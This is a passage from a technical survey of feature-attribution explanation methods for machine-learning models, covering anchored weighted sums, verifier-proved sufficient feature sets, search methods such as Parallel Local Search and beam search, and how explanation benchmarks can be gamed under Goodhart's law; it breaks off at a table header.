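Even checking the relevance error of a single sum is hard, because it depends only on the inputs that match. The fidelity error is easier to estimate, since every random input contributes to it. Koriche and colleagues prove that, for an anchored sum with at most k terms,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

The proof starts with inputs that keep the original values of all k features in the sum. These always match, so the probability of a match is at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. Anchoring makes the total equal to f(x) on matching inputs, so the fidelity and relevance errors measure the same gap there. The relevance error is largest when the whole fidelity error comes from matching inputs, and it then equals the fidelity error divided by the probability of a match.

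| σ | Chance that a feature changes | Factor for k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3 |

On a dataset of credit applications, the best five-term sums had an average fidelity error of 0.107 at σ = 1. The bound guarantees only that the relevance error is below 4.8 × 0.107, or about 0.51, which is close to the error rate of random guessing. The measured relevance error was much lower, at 0.007.

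A larger σ gives a stronger guarantee, but about a smaller neighbourhood. At σ = 3, a random variant of an input with 40 features differs from the original in only about two features. A low fidelity error guarantees a low relevance error, but the relevance error can also be low when the fidelity error is high. In the loan example, with k = 2 and σ = 0, the bound on the relevance error is 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75, while the true relevance error is 0.

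### Two ways to search

Koriche and colleagues propose two searches. Both draw m random inputs, label them with the model, and look for the anchored sum with the lowest fidelity error on this sample.

Mixed-integer programming finds the exact optimum for the sample. It gives each feature an on-off switch, allows at most k switches to be on, and forces a feature's weight to zero when its switch is off. A solver then rules out whole groups of switch settings until it can prove that none is better than the best one found. This takes exponential time in the worst case.

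With enough samples, the true relevance error is, with high probability, at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k × (fidelity error on the sample + ε). The number of samples needed doesn't depend on σ and grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but it is still large. For five terms, 100 features, ε = 0.1 and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the theorem requires about 2.9 million samples. At σ = 1, the ε term alone adds 0.48 to the bound.

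Iterative hard thresholding is much faster but only approximate. It starts with a constant sum equal to the model's output. At each step it adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, then replaces the result with the nearest anchored sum with at most k terms. It can find this nearest sum exactly and quickly, so every step ends with a valid explanation.

The guarantee for this search multiplies the best fidelity error on the sample by 1 + 81k cosh²(σ/2), which is about 516 for k = 5 and σ = 1. Since no relevance error can exceed 1, the guarantee is informative for these values only if the best fidelity error is below about 0.0004, which is lower than the average on any dataset in the experiment. Both the multiplier and the number of samples needed grow with σ. Koriche and colleagues accept that the theorem's value is mainly qualitative, so the case for this search depends on how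 it performs in practice.

### The experiment

Koriche and colleagues tested both searches on 16 tabular datasets, eight with labels and eight with numerical outputs. They turned each attribute into at most four yes-or-no features, giving each dataset between 12 and 1,652 features, and trained a small neural network on each dataset. They explained ten inputs per dataset with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples, and ran LIME and MAPLE on the same 160 tasks.

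The table gives average errors on fresh random inputs for seven of the datasets. "Exact" is mixed-integer programming and "fast" is iterative hard thresholding.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact | Relevance error, fast | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.137 |
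| Income (Adult) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.405 |
| Musk | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.133 |
| California housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.047 |

LIME's average fidelity error was equal to or lower than the exact search's on 15 of the 16 datasets. Its average relevance error was higher on 15 and tied on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3 between LIME's error and the exact search's. Errors on the ten inputs within a dataset often varied by as much as the averages, so the gap on any one dataset is uncertain, and the consistent direction across datasets is stronger evidence.

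LIME kept to five terms but never met the anchoring condition. The average gap between its sum and the model's output ranged from 0.026 to 0.783, depending on the dataset. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks the gap exceeded 1, and a sum that falls short by more than 1 gives the wrong label. LIME's advantage in fidelity tended to be greater on tasks with larger gaps (correlation 0.92). This makes sense, because a sum that doesn't have to pass through one particular point can fit the others better.

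Koriche and colleagues left MAPLE out of the comparison of relevance errors for two reasons. It failed to meet the anchoring condition on 84 per cent of tasks, and the number of terms it used ranged from one to an average of 598.

For the two anchored searches, the measured relevance error never exceeded 1.95 times the fidelity error, far below the bound of 4.8 times. For LIME, whose sums aren't anchored, the ratio was 5.2 on the cancer drug data, so the bound can fail without anchoring.

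Within its limit of 120 seconds, the solver proved its answer optimal for every input on the ten datasets with up to 69 features, but for only 2 of the 60 inputs on the six datasets with 149 or more. The fast search took between 0.06 and 0.14 seconds on every dataset, though it ran on a graphics processor and the solver did not. Its fidelity error on the sample was never more than 6 per cent above the solver's. There is therefore little reason to wait for the solver on inputs with many features.

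The anchored searches improved with more samples, up to a few thousand. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both searches had lower relevance errors with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. Koriche and colleagues also varied k from 1 to 8 and σ from 0 to 1.75 on four datasets, and LIME had the higher relevance error at every setting.

The set-up limits how far the results apply to realistic inputs. At σ = 1, a random variant in the Nomao data differs from the original on about 40 of its 149 features, so it is not a close neighbour. A variant can also fall into two ranges of the same attribute at once, as in the 2024 experiments with constraint programming. Because k counts yes-or-no features, several of the five terms may concern one attribute.

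### Should the sum have to match?

Anchoring is easiest to defend when the output is a number. A customer who adds up the contributions to her interest rate expects to get the rate she was charged. For a yes-or-no decision, a total of 0.75 instead of 1 still gives the right label. LIME and MAPLE are designed to keep the error low over a whole neighbourhood, not to match the model exactly at its centre, so counting how often they violate anchoring mainly confirms that they were built for a different problem.

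The higher relevance error is a more serious criticism, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to the missing anchor. Anchoring must help by steering the search towards different features, because correcting the mismatch alone doesn't change the relevance error. For example, if a sum gives 0.75 where the model outputs 1, adding a constant of 0.25 anchors it, but every other total rises by the same amount, so the same inputs match as before.

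In the loan model, for example, one applicant has high income, a guarantor and long employment but also high debt, and the model approves them through C and D. The table covers every weighted sum of two features without a constant, with all 16 feature combinations equally likely.

| Features in the sum | Lowest fidelity error, not anchored | Lowest fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|
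| C and D | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0 |
| A and C, or A and D | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| B and C, or B and D | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Without anchoring, all six pairs fit equally well, so a search may pick one that includes her high debt (B), even though fixing B lowers the chance of approval. An anchored sum has to add up to +1, which is hard to achieve with a feature that counts against approval, so the anchored search avoids B. LIME may have lost precision in the same way in the experiment. Koriche and colleagues did not include a version of LIME restricted to features that favour the decision, which would have tested this. They also left out Anchors, which aims at precision directly, because it returns a set of features rather than a sum.

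Even the anchored search can't distinguish the pair C and D from the pair A and C, because a weighted sum has no term for two features that matter only together. Koriche and colleagues suggest adding products of features as terms, which could separate the two pairs.

Anchoring also doesn't guarantee that a sum is informative. Plumb and colleagues point out that a constant equal to the model's output matches it perfectly at the input but explains nothing. Such a constant satisfies both conditions of the 2026 method. For the applicant with all four features, at σ = 3, the constant 1 has a fidelity error of 0.009, while the sum that gives A and B a weight of 1/2 each has an error of 0.025. The constant has the lower error because the model approves nearly everyone in such a small neighbourhood. Koriche and colleagues don't report the relevance error of the constant alone, so their results don't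 show how much of the low error on the credit data, for example, comes from the features in the sums.

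## Explanations proved by a network verifier

A rule or weighted sum found by sampling may have exceptions that the sample missed. A network verifier can prove that there are none. Given a neural network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, this program either proves that no input in the region meets the condition or finds one that does. Researchers mostly use verifiers to check whether tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, but the same kind of query can prove that a set of features is sufficient.

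### Turning the question into a query

To test a set of features S for an input x, a program holds the features in S at their values in x and lets every other feature vary by up to a chosen radius ε. It then asks the verifier for an input in this region that gets a different class. If there is none, S is sufficient in the following sense:

f(z) = f(x) for every z with z_i = x_i for i in S, and |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every other i.

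The idea comes from logic, where abduction means looking for facts that would imply an observed conclusion. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied it to machine learning in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019). In their version, the free features could take any value. Many later methods added the radius because it makes the queries easier to solve.

A simple way to answer a query is to calculate a range that each class's score must fall within. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features, three hidden units and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network chooses class 2. Suppose features 2 and 3 stay at 1 while feature 1 varies between 0 and 1. The first hidden unit adds up the features with weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between 3 and 5.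 The second also ranges from 3 to 5, and the third from 6 to 7. Class 1 gives these units weights of 2, 1 and 1, so its score lies between 15 and 22. The same calculation gives 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2 therefore scores higher whatever the value of feature 1, so features 2 and 3 guarantee the decision.

When the ranges overlap, the held features may still be sufficient. With no features held, class 1 scores range from 0 to 22 and class 2 scores from 10 to 55. Class 2 still wins for every input, because class 1 reaches 22 only when all three features are 1, and class 2 then scores 55. A complete verifier, which can always determine whether a set is sufficient, would prove that the empty set is. A search that only compares ranges would keep a feature it doesn't need, though its explanation would still be sufficient.

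### The deletion loop

A program can use a verifier to find a minimal sufficient set of features. It starts with the complete input and tries to drop each feature once, removing it only if the verifier proves that the remaining features are still sufficient.

In the points model, approval takes 5 points, and the applicant has high income (3 points), low debt (2), a guarantor (2) and long employment (1). Suppose the loop tries dropping high income first. The other three features total 5 points, which is still enough for approval, so it drops income. Dropping any of the remaining features would leave too few points, so the result is low debt, a guarantor and long employment.

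If the loop starts with the feature worth the fewest points, it drops long employment, which leaves 7 points, and then the guarantor, which leaves 5. It has to keep the other two features, high income and low debt. Both results are minimal, but only this pair is the smallest.

The loop never has to reconsider a feature it has kept. Suppose that at some step, without high income in the set, some values of the free features changed the decision. Those values are still possible after more features are dropped, so high income is still needed. Equivalently, adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because this only rules out some of the combinations, all of which give the same decision. Precision lacks this property because it is the share of combinations that give the same decision, and adding a feature can lower that share.

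Order also matters for real networks. Bassan and colleagues explained a network's decisions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When the loop started with the pixels to which the output was least sensitive, the average explanation had 153 pixels. Ordering them by Shapley values, a measure of each feature's contribution from game theory, gave an average of 176 pixels. Going through the image in pixel order gave 231.

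A smallest set is so hard to find for a general network that most verifier-based methods find a minimal one instead. Each query in the loop can still be slow.

### Shrinking the network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation needed for verifier queries by running most of them on a smaller network. The method merges neurons that behave similarly over the region in question, such as several whose outputs all stay close to 1. The smaller network returns a range for each class instead of a single score, and these ranges always include the original network's scores. If the chosen class's range lies above all the others throughout the region, the original network also chooses that class throughout the region.

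In the example with three hidden units, merging them all gives one unit with a range of 3 to 7 when features 2 and 3 are held. The class scores then range from 12 to 28 and from 31 to 59, which still proves the decision because the ranges don't overlap. With only feature 3 held, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap and so don't prove it. Merging only the first two units narrows these ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that feature 3 is enough.

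For each feature, the search goes as follows:

1. Shrink the network, to 10 per cent of its neurons at first, and ask whether the set is sufficient without the feature. If so, drop the feature.
2. Otherwise, take the counterexample and run it through the original network. If the original decision changes, keep the feature.
3. If it doesn't change, the counterexample may be a side effect of merging. Split some merged neurons, so that the network grows by 10 percentage points, and ask again. At 100 per cent, the network is the original one.

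Bassan and colleagues compared this search with the plain loop on MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. They let each pixel vary by 0.01, or by 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because that network was not very robust. They recorded the explanation sizes after a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

| Dataset | Pixels in image | Size at time limit, plain loop | Size at time limit, shrunken networks | Seconds in total, plain loop | Seconds in total, shrunken networks |
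|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 409 | 204 | 208 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 449 | 308 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 502 | 231 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

The new search cut the time taken by 36 to 56 per cent. Its explanations were smaller only because the time limit stopped the plain loop at an earlier stage. Without a limit, both searches reach the same set because they try the features in the same order. The new search is faster because a small network is enough to test many of the features. For the traffic-sign network, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10 per cent of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90 per cent.

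The method helped little on a small medical-text network, where the time fell from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds. On a network that guides a taxiing aircraft, it took 36 seconds per explanation. Earlier work had reported 8,815 seconds, but the earlier method was not rerun under the same conditions.

Bassan and colleagues also used the verifier to check explanations from Anchors. Only 25 per cent were sufficient on MNIST, 17 per cent on GTSRB and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10. Anchors took about a second or less per image. It is designed for high precision on random inputs, not for a guarantee, and random sampling can easily miss the single worst case that a verifier searches for.

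### Additive networks

Some networks have a structure that makes even the smallest set easy to find. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

f(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + ... + f_n(x_n).

A neural additive model applies a separate function f_i to each feature and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no decision, it answers yes if the total f(x) is at least zero. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that each feature can change the total by at most a fixed amount. If the answer is yes, the largest possible loss from feature i is f_i(x_i) minus the lowest value f_i takes within the radius. A set of features is sufficient exactly when the largest possible losses from all the features left free add up to no more than f(x).

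The points model is a simple additive model in which each feature's points are its possible loss. The ranking that finds this model's smallest set also works here. A program frees the features with the smallest losses first.

Calculating each loss exactly could take too long, but the program only needs their order. For each feature, it starts with a range that contains the minimum of f_i and uses the verifier to check whether f_i always stays above the midpoint. It then discards the half that can't contain the minimum, and repeats this until the ranges of different features no longer overlap. Each check involves a network with a single input, and the checks can run in parallel. Nearly equal losses take more rounds to separate.

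Once the features are in order, the program can find how many of the most important ones to fix by testing the middle of the list, then the middle of the half that contains the answer, and so on. With 1,000 features, this takes about ten queries to the complete model instead of the 1,000 that the plain loop needs.

The experiments compared this method with the plain loop under two orders of deletion.

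| Dataset | Features, smallest set | Features, loop in listed order | Features, loop by sensitivity | Seconds, smallest set | Seconds, loop in listed order | Seconds, loop by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 36 | 635 | 637 |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 133 | 474 | 408 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 318 | 146 | 250 |

These explanations are short enough to read. The method was slower than both loops on FICO HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, so making fewer queries to the complete model doesn't always save time. On CREDIT, the loop that deleted features by sensitivity found explanations very close to the smallest size, though it could not prove that they were.

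People usually interpret additive models by plotting each f_i, which they do by sampling it at many points. Bassan and colleagues tested whether sampling could replace a verifier by using 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each query. The explanations took about five seconds on CREDIT and seven on FICO HELOC, and averaged about three features. But the verifier could confirm only 31 per cent of them as sufficient on CREDIT and 25 per cent on FICO HELOC, because sampling can miss a narrow dip in one of the curves that would reverse the decision.

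### What interactions cost

An additive model can't represent features that matter only in combination, as in the loan model that approves an applicant with A and B, or with C and D. In any additive model, the totals for applicants with only {A, B} and only {C, D} add up to the same number as the totals for applicants with only {A, C} and only {B, D}. The loan model approves the first two applicants and refuses the other two, so an additive model that matched it would need the first sum to be non-negative and the second to be negative, which is impossible if they are equal.

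Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study additive models that also have small networks for groups of features. For example, the loan model can start at −0.5, add 1 if A and B both hold, and add 1 if C and D both hold. Refaeli and colleagues prove that adding these networks makes finding a smallest sufficient set as hard as it is for neural networks in general, even if group size is capped at a fixed number of features.

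When two groups overlap, any free feature they share has to take the same value in both, so a program can't work out the worst case for each group separately. Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this.

One approach is to require a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if a free feature takes different values in different groups. Suppose feature 2 belongs to two groups. When it is 0, the groups contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so leaving the feature free is safe. But the stronger guarantee also has to cover the case where the feature is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The total is then −4, so the feature has to stay in the explanation. Every set that passes this test is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set.

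The other is to build the model so that its interactions form small clusters that share no features. The worst case in each cluster is then independent of the others, and the search finds a true smallest set. In the loan model, the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}. The applicant with all four features has a total of 1.5. Freeing either or both features of a cluster can lower the total by up to 1, so the search can free one whole cluster but no feature of the other. The smallest sets are therefore {A, B} and {C, D}, as before.

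In both cases, a verifier calculates upper and lower bounds on the possible losses, and an optimisation program searches for the smallest set twice, once with the upper bounds and once with the lower bounds. If the two sets differ in size, the verifier tightens the bounds and the program searches again.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets, letting features vary by 0.1. The table gives average explanation sizes for six of them, as a percentage of all features. "Plain loop" shows the smaller of the averages from two deletion orders.

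| Dataset | All pairs interact, stronger guarantee | All pairs interact, plain loop | Separate clusters, smallest set | Separate clusters, plain loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 25.7 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| California Housing | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 50.6 | 39.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| German Credit | 64.9 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 54.8 |
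| HELOC | 38.4 | 72.0 | 21.1 | 55.2 |

The stronger guarantee gave the smallest explanations on average for only four of the nine datasets, but it was faster than the plain loop on eight. With separate clusters, the new method gave the smallest explanations on average for all nine, as the theorem requires, and was fastest on seven. Several of the plain loop's average times, including those on HELOC with all pairs interacting, are close to 3,600 seconds. This suggests that a one-hour limit stopped many runs early, which would explain part of the difference in size.

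Restricting the interactions to clusters caused little loss of accuracy. The test score fell by about one percentage point on California Housing and by less on Bike Sharing, and it stayed the same or rose on the other seven datasets. Larger clusters are harder to search because each added feature doubles the number of possible sets of free features within a cluster. For Bike Sharing, Refaeli and colleagues trained models whose interactions involved up to two, three or four features, in clusters of up to four, five or six. The test score rose from 0.916 to 0.930, but the search no longer finished for every input at the largest setting.

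### How much a proof covers

The proof covers only inputs within the radius. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, a radius of 0.01 allows only changes too small to notice. An MNIST explanation with 153 pixels therefore guarantees that the network still classifies the image as a 7 when the other 631 pixels change imperceptibly, but not when they take arbitrary values. The 153 pixels must also keep their exact values, so the guarantee covers far fewer inputs than an Anchors rule with ranges.

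The size of an explanation depends strongly on the radius. On MNIST, the average was 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007, 153 at 0.01 and 219 at 0.012. If the radius is small enough, no change within it can flip the decision, and the smallest explanation is empty. This seems common in the clustered models for the Breast Cancer dataset. The smallest explanations there contain an average of 1.6 per cent of the 30 features, or about half a feature, so at least half of these explanations must be empty. An empty explanation proves that the decision is stable near the input, but it doesn't identify the features that led to the decision.

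At larger radii, the sets may be too long to read as a list. A set of pixels can still form a recognisable shape. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, one proved explanation for a traffic sign consists mainly of the edges of its symbol. On GTSRB, 93 per cent of the pixels in the proved explanations lay within the marked position of the sign, compared with 60 per cent for Anchors. The explanations therefore look sensible, but this result does not show whether people can use them. Users can stop the search early and keep a larger set that is already proved sufficient.

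All these methods depend on verifiers that can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Bassan and colleagues argue in both papers that verifiers are improving rapidly and that their methods will benefit, because they reduce the number of queries or the computation each query takes with any verifier. Verifiers also have numerical tolerances and time limits, so in practice a guarantee of minimality depends on the verifier resolving every query.

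The largest network in these experiments classifies CIFAR-10 images and has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers. If its published dimensions are right, it has about 4.2 million weights. Llama 3, the language model that Yu and colleagues explained by sampling, has nearly 2,000 times as many.

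## Search methods compared on the same score

Anchors, LIME and the verifier-based searches optimise different things, so a comparison of their explanations is partly a comparison of their goals. Some researchers have instead fixed one score and tested which method finds the best-scoring feature set. Most of these experiments use text classifiers and scores that measure how the output changes when words are removed.

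### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for the smallest set of features that keeps the model's output at or above a threshold τ when a neutral value replaces every other feature. The neutral value is usually the feature's average over the data. They call such a set a sufficient input subset. Unlike a sufficient set, it is only guaranteed to keep the output at or above τ for that one replacement.

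The search works backwards from the complete input:

1. Mask each remaining feature in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the output least.
2. Repeat until no features remain, recording the order.
3. Restore features in the reverse order until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
4. Mask that subset permanently and search the remaining features for another, until they can no longer reach τ.

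In step 2, the search continues to the empty set because the output can fall below τ and then rise again as it removes more features. Stopping at the first fall could miss a smaller subset.

The loan model approves applicants who have both A and B or both C and D. If an applicant has all four features, and masking a feature means she lacks it, then masking any one feature leaves her loan approved, so the search may mask A first. It then masks B, because masking C or D would lose her the loan. Restoring the last two features gives {C, D}, and step 4 finds {A, B}.

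The subsets can't share features, however. If a different model approved anyone with A and B or with A and C, the search would return only one of those pairs.

Carter and colleagues prove that masking any single feature of a subset their search finds takes the output below τ. Of the sets the search visited, this subset is also the smallest that keeps the output at or above τ, though a smaller one may exist. For a text of 100 words, the first pass takes 5,050 queries.

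They tested the search on a neural network that rates the aroma of beers from written reviews, with the threshold τ set to 0.85. They compared it with LIME and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. When these methods selected as many words as the new search, the model's output for those words alone was often far below the threshold. When they could add words until the output reached the threshold, their explanations were significantly longer. This is unsurprising, because only the new search chose its words by testing them jointly against the model.

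A test on DNA is more informative because no method had access to the binding patterns used to judge it, so none could optimise for them. Carter and colleagues explained 422 networks that each predict whether a particular protein binds to a DNA sequence, and compared the explanations with binding patterns known to biologists. The subsets their method selected were closer to these patterns than the other methods' selections. The test assumes, however, that the networks learned the same patterns that biologists found.

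### Parallel Local Search

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) ran a larger comparison with a limit on computation. They trained ten copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, on each of six text datasets. They then trained ten more copies on both full texts and texts with most words hidden, so that the shortened texts used for scoring would be closer to the training data.

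Hase and colleagues scored each method on sufficiency, where lower is better, and comprehensiveness, where higher is better. They averaged each score over explanations containing 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation.

They compared LIME, Anchors and Integrated Gradients with random search, which draws random sets of the right size and keeps the best, and with four new searches. Two of the new searches use gradients to choose the next set, and a third tries sets in the order that LIME's weights suggest. The fourth, Parallel Local Search, works as follows:

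1. Start with a random set of k words and compute its score.
2. Swap one word in the set for one outside it. If the search has already tried the resulting set, keep swapping until it reaches a new one.
3. Move to the new set if its score is better, and otherwise stay at the old one.
4. Repeat until the run has used its 100 queries.

Ten such searches run in parallel and share a record of the sets already tried. The best set found across all runs becomes the explanation. The table gives results in percentage points for the models also trained on partly hidden texts.

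| Dataset | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random search | Sufficiency, Parallel Local Search | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random search | Comprehensiveness, Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
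| FEVER | 0.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | −5.9 | −6.0 | −9.8 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| SST-2 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 49.3 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its largest leads over the next best method were 5.4 points of sufficiency on Evidence Inference and 17 points of comprehensiveness on BoolQ with ordinary training. Anchors and Integrated Gradients did worse than random search in every comparison that included them. Anchors is designed for high precision under random replacements, so its low scores here are weak evidence of how well it achieves that.

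Hase and colleagues used the 500 shortest SST-2 texts, which let them find the true optimum by trying every set. Parallel Local Search came within 0.01 points of it on both scores, but random search came within 0.3 points. Local search has a clear advantage only when there are too many sets for random search to sample well.

Each method could run the model up to 1,000 times per explanation, but the searches could use more runs per input. LIME ranks the words once and takes explanations of all four lengths from that ranking, whereas the searches start again for each length and so could run the model up to 4,000 times. When Hase and colleagues limited the searches to 250 runs per length, search methods did better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME did better in eight, seven of them on comprehensiveness. With this limit, LIME scored 33.9 on comprehensiveness for the ordinary models on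 FEVER, and Parallel Local Search scored 25.8. LIME is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants explanations of several lengths from a small number of model runs.

### Beam search on the evaluation score

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the model, the input and the explanation, so a program can search directly for the explanation with the best score. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone would instead compute LIME's weights and hope that they score well.

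In Zhou and Shah's version, an explanation ranks all the words of a text. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the model's output as words are removed one by one, starting with the most important. Sufficiency is the average gap from the output on the full text as words are added to an empty text in the same order. The combined score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

Beam search builds the ranking from the top, adding one word at a time to the most promising partial rankings. It can score partial rankings because the combined score is a sum, and each term depends only on the words ranked so far.

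The comparison used a sentiment classifier's decisions on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Keeping 100 partial rankings at a time, the search reached an average combined score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME. It took 4.37 seconds per explanation, and LIME took 4.75. A greedy search, which keeps only one partial ranking, scored 0.697, still better than LIME, and took 0.38 seconds, less than a tenth of LIME's time.

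The combined score can fail to distinguish explanations that are useful for different purposes. For the loan applicant with all four features, the ranking A, B, C, D scores 0.4 on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while the ranking A, C, B, D scores 0.6 on both. The first ranking begins with a pair of features that guarantees approval, and the second begins with a pair whose removal leads to rejection. All 24 possible rankings have a combined score of 0, so even a perfect search would have to choose among them arbitrarily.

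### When a score becomes a definition

Zhou and Shah call their general conclusion the duality of definition and evaluation. Any score defines an explanation method, which is to return the explanation with the best score. Conversely, any explanation method defines a score, which is how closely another explanation matches the method's output.

Occlusion weights each word by how much the model's output falls when that word alone is removed. One published score is the rank correlation between an explanation's weights and those same falls, so occlusion gets a perfect 1.0 by construction. LIME's score of 0.527 measures only how closely its weights agree with occlusion's.

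Likewise, a good result on a score that a search has optimised is not independent evidence that the explanation is right. The 5.4-point lead of Parallel Local Search shows that it is a better optimiser. Its explanations are also better if the reader needs sufficiency, but the experiment can't establish whether the reader does. As Shanklin and colleagues argue, the choice of score needs its own justification.

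Hase and colleagues discuss an example from earlier critics of search, in which a model reads a string of digits and reports whether it contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer returns a single 8, even though the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, and that anyone who wants to know which digits the model used should define "used" precisely and search for that. In defending the search method this way, they concede that an optimal explanation can leave out most of what the model processed.

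### Goodhart's law in explanation benchmarks

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues raised scores on the ERASER benchmark without improving any explanation (*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, 2023). They put a text classifier inside a wrapper with a second model, which detects whether an input is a complete text, the highlighted words alone or the text without them. For complete texts, the wrapper returns the classifier's original output. It gives the predicted label full confidence when the input is the highlighted words alone and zero confidence when the input is the remaining text.

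On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's highlights from 0.38 to 0.82 without changing the classifier's accuracy on the reviews or the method of choosing highlights. It also raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65. Random words with the wrapper had a higher combined score (0.77) than LIME without it (0.37).

Hsia and colleagues showed that these scores can change from poor to nearly perfect while the model's behaviour on complete texts stays the same. They did this by altering the model, which a search for explanations cannot do, so they did not show that searches inflate their scores in this way. However, an ordinary model's responses to some handfuls of scattered words may be extreme by accident, and a search that tries a thousand word sets can easily find them.

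Training on partly hidden texts, as Hase and colleagues did, should make accidents rarer. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) proposes building models for which deletion scores are reliable by design, then optimising explanations against those scores. But such training does not guarantee that a score measures what the model used. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which judges explanations with a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked texts. They chose ten words from each film review using only the predicted label and the frequency of words in the training data. The evaluator recovered the label from these words with 83.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.5 per cent for the original classifier on whole reviews. This drop of 8.8 points was smaller than the 10 points that Hsia and colleagues had set as the sign of a bad explanation, so the ten words passed, although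 the procedure for choosing them never examined which words had influenced the classifier.

A search can also make a score easier to interpret. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses beam search to find the best and worst scores that any ranking could get on a given input, then rescales the actual score relative to those two limits. On the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second.

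Two models can get different scores even when their explanations are exact. Edin and colleagues give the example of two models that are each a weighted sum of four features, with the true weights as the explanation. The comprehensiveness score is 0.75 for weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but 0.90 for weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. They list Hase and colleagues among eleven studies that compare such scores across models. This effect of the model on the score casts doubt on comparisons between the two kinds of training in the 2021 experiment, but much less on comparisons between search methods applied to the same models.

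### Tests that the search did not optimise

One way to address Goodhart's law is to judge an explanation by a score that the search did not use. Zhou and Shah tried this with several scores, including the share of words that must be removed, in order of importance, before the decision changes.

Another reply is to use models whose reasons are known. Zhou and Shah replaced the labels in their dataset with random ones and planted clues to the new labels in the texts. Depending on the test, the clue was an added word such as "terrible" or "excellent", an added sentence, or a change to common words, such as "a" to "the". A model trained on these texts can predict the labels only from the clues. The last column of the table shows the share of clue words that each method ranked at the top, averaged over six such tests.

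| Method | Combined score, optimised by beam search | Words removed to change the decision (low is good) | Rank correlation with single-word removal | Clue words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
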